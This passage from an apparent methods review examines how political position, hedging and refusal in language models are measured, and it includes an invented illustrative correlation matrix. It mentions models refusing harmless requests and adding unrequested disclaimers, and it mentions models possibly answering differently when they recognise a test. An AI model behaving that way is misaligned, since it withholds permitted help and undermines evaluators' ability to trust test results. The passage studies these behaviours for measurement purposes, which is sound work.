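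Here the traits are position (P) and hedging (H), and the methods are a quiz, essays on neutrally worded topics, and paired requests. Higher P means further right. For the paired requests, P is the gap between the model's answers for the two sides, and H is its average hedging. The correlations below are invented, for a sample of 40 models that mostly lean left, and the numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

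| | P quiz | H quiz | P essay | H essay | P paired | H paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P quiz | (0.95) | | | | | |
| H quiz | 0.64 | (0.93) | | | | |
| P essay | 0.41 | 0.12 | (0.88) | | | |
| H essay | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.13 | (0.90) | | |
| P paired | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.04 | (0.80) | |
| H paired | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.04 | (0.88) |

The three hedging scores agree well with one another, at 0.64 to 0.68. The position scores from essays and paired requests also agree, at 0.61, and are almost unrelated to hedging.

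Of the six scores, the quiz's position score is the most reliable but the least valid. It correlates more strongly with hedging in the quiz (0.64) than with position in the essays (0.41) or the paired requests (0.33). Something specific to the quiz format could explain the 0.64 alone, but the quiz's position score also correlates with hedging in the essays (0.51) and the paired requests (0.48), so general hedging is affecting the score. The likely cause is midpoint coding, which shifts the scores of left-leaning models towards zero, and so to the right, when they hedge. If the cause were that right-leaning models hedged more, the other two position scores should also correlate with hedging, and they don't.

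With 40 models, a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.64, so small differences between cells in such a matrix mean little. Low agreement between methods can also reflect a real difference in behaviour, because a model can favour one side in a quiz and still help both sides equally with their essays. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether "position" should cover both behaviours.

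Measures often fail tests of discriminant validity. In their study of models answering as Lithuanian employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the correlations between items from different subscales to those between items from the same subscale. On average across 37 models, 67% of subscale pairs were too alike to count as separate traits.

### Do political quizzes agree with each other?

Sakhawat and colleagues built a multitrait-multimethod matrix from three political quizzes: the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values. Scores for the same trait on different quizzes correlated at 0.82 on average. Different traits correlated at 0.34 within a quiz and 0.18 between quizzes. Under Campbell and Fiske's method, valid measures should show this pattern.

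Comparison with other tests supports the validity of the Political Compass's economic axis, which correlated at 0.92 with the economic axis of 8Values and at 0.91 with that of SapplyValues. The Compass labels its social axis libertarian to authoritarian, but that axis correlated at only 0.03 with the SapplyValues score for authority. It correlated at 0.72 with the score for cultural progressivism after the two scales were aligned in direction. When 26 models took the Compass ten times each, differences between models explained 95.5% of the variance in social scores. For these models, the social axis is highly repeatable but seems to measure something other than what its label suggests.

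The average of 0.82 depends partly on how Sakhawat and colleagues matched the traits. They report that every same-trait correlation was statistically significant, so the correlation of 0.03 can't be one of them. They had presumably already matched the Compass's social axis with progressivism, which makes the agreement look better than a reader who relied on the labels would expect.

The p-values also look too small. They fit a sample of about 70, which is what seven models tested with ten prompt wordings each would give, and the wordings are not independent respondents. With seven respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.72 would run from −0.07 to 0.95. Fortunately, the paper also reports this correlation for average scores as −0.64. If that figure covers the 26 models, as it appears to, the interval for its size is 0.34 to 0.82, which supports the link with progressivism. (The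 paper treats the two figures as the same correlation with the direction reversed, but reversing a scale changes only the sign.)

All three methods are forced-choice quizzes, which is their main limitation for separating ideology from hedging. The models were instructed to return a single answer code without explanation. Two of the quizzes had a neutral option, but the prompt discouraged its use. Any habit that affects one quiz could affect the others in the same way, and the matrix has no hedging score that would reveal it.

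### Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour?

Even quizzes that agree with each other may not predict what a model writes for its users. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this for sexism, racism and morality. They gave 17 models an established questionnaire on each and compared the scores with a related task:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers compared how often stereotypical words appeared.
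- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving to the same city.
- For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice followed a given moral value. Its judgments matched human labels in 88 of 100 cases.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores, for example, correlated at 0.47. But the scores were at best weakly related to behaviour, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't.

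The evidence for sexism is weaker than it looks. Jung and colleagues treat "communal" words as stereotypically female, but their published list of these words includes "her" and "him" and not "his", so a letter that praises "her work" scores as more communal than one that praises "his work". The comparison with behaviour covers only 16 models, so this could easily distort the ranking. The racism result doesn't have this problem. Jung and colleagues did not test political leaning, but they list it as a topic for further research.

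Such gaps may also arise because questionnaires written for people cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with 300 new items about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales, all with reliability of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models and had 151 people rate 300 of them.

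The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09. Two of the scales measure traits close to refusal and hedging. *Guardedness*, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, correlated at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below average for guardedness on the questionnaire, but people rated its responses as slightly more guarded than average. *Verbosity*, which covers disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers, correlated at 0.40, but the confidence interval includes zero.

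Unreliable human ratings can't explain the result for guardedness. An observed correlation is limited by the reliability of both measures:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{questionnaire}}\times\text{rel}_{\text{ratings}}}.$$

The ratings had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect relationship would still have produced a correlation of nearly 0.8. The responses came from only 20 prompts, which may not have brought out much caution. Still, asking a model whether it hedges can't replace reading its answers.

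Contreras also wrote items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −0.07), even when the items covered the same kind of behaviour.

Political quizzes may be more valid than questions about a model's own caution, because an answer about taxes expresses a position, while an answer about caution only describes the model. *Framing the Narrative* found a correlation of 0.58 between multiple-choice and written answers, which suggests that the quizzes are more valid, at least when both formats ask about the same issues.

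Quiz scores seem less useful for predicting behaviour in other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues found no significant relationship between 26 models' quiz scores and their errors in labelling the politics of news articles. This is weak evidence of no relationship, since a sample of 26 would reliably detect only correlations above about 0.5. The result closest to significance was the relationship between progressivism and the difference in errors between far-right and far-left articles ($p=0.066$). Debevc and colleagues changed models' politics by assigning them political roles. The roles had a modest effect on hate-speech detection compared with the size of the model and the group that the speech targeted. A regulator who wants to know whether a model moderates content fairly should therefore test it on content moderation.

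### What a study should report

Readers can judge whether a slant score supports a particular use only if the study reports the following.

- The construct and the intended use. "Which side the model picks when a US user demands a one-word answer" is a construct that a quiz can measure, while "the model's ideology" is too vague to test. The description should include who appears to be asking, because Törnberg and Schimmel found that the asker's stated identity changes the score. It should also mention whether the prompts look like a test. Chalkidis notes that models may answer differently when they can recognize a closed question as a test item.
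- Coverage of answered items, meaning how many items the model took a side on and which ones.
- Separate scores for position, hedging and refusal, with hedging and refusal also broken down by side. If the study also reports a combined score, it should give the formula and the result of a two-by-two test.
- The spread across prompts and languages, reported separately from the spread across repeated runs. Debevc and colleagues used 14 languages, which is more than most studies can afford, but even two or three would show whether a ranking holds. Lin argues that comparing models on a trait also requires evidence of measurement invariance.
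- Validation of the judge against people, on the same kind of text and for each score. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers often compare a model's labels with those of another program. Of seven papers that used a standard tool such as a word-counting dictionary for this, five had not checked the tool on their own task. Agreement between two automated measures can mislead. In the study by Contreras, questionnaire scores for how responsive a model is correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.
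- The exact model version, the system prompt, the settings and the dates of testing. Sakhawat and colleagues list Mistral Large and Qwen 3.5 Flash among the seven models in their test of prompt wording, but the results name Mistral Medium and Qwen3 235B instead. A reader can't tell which models produced those scores, and nobody can repeat the test to find out whether a newer version has changed.
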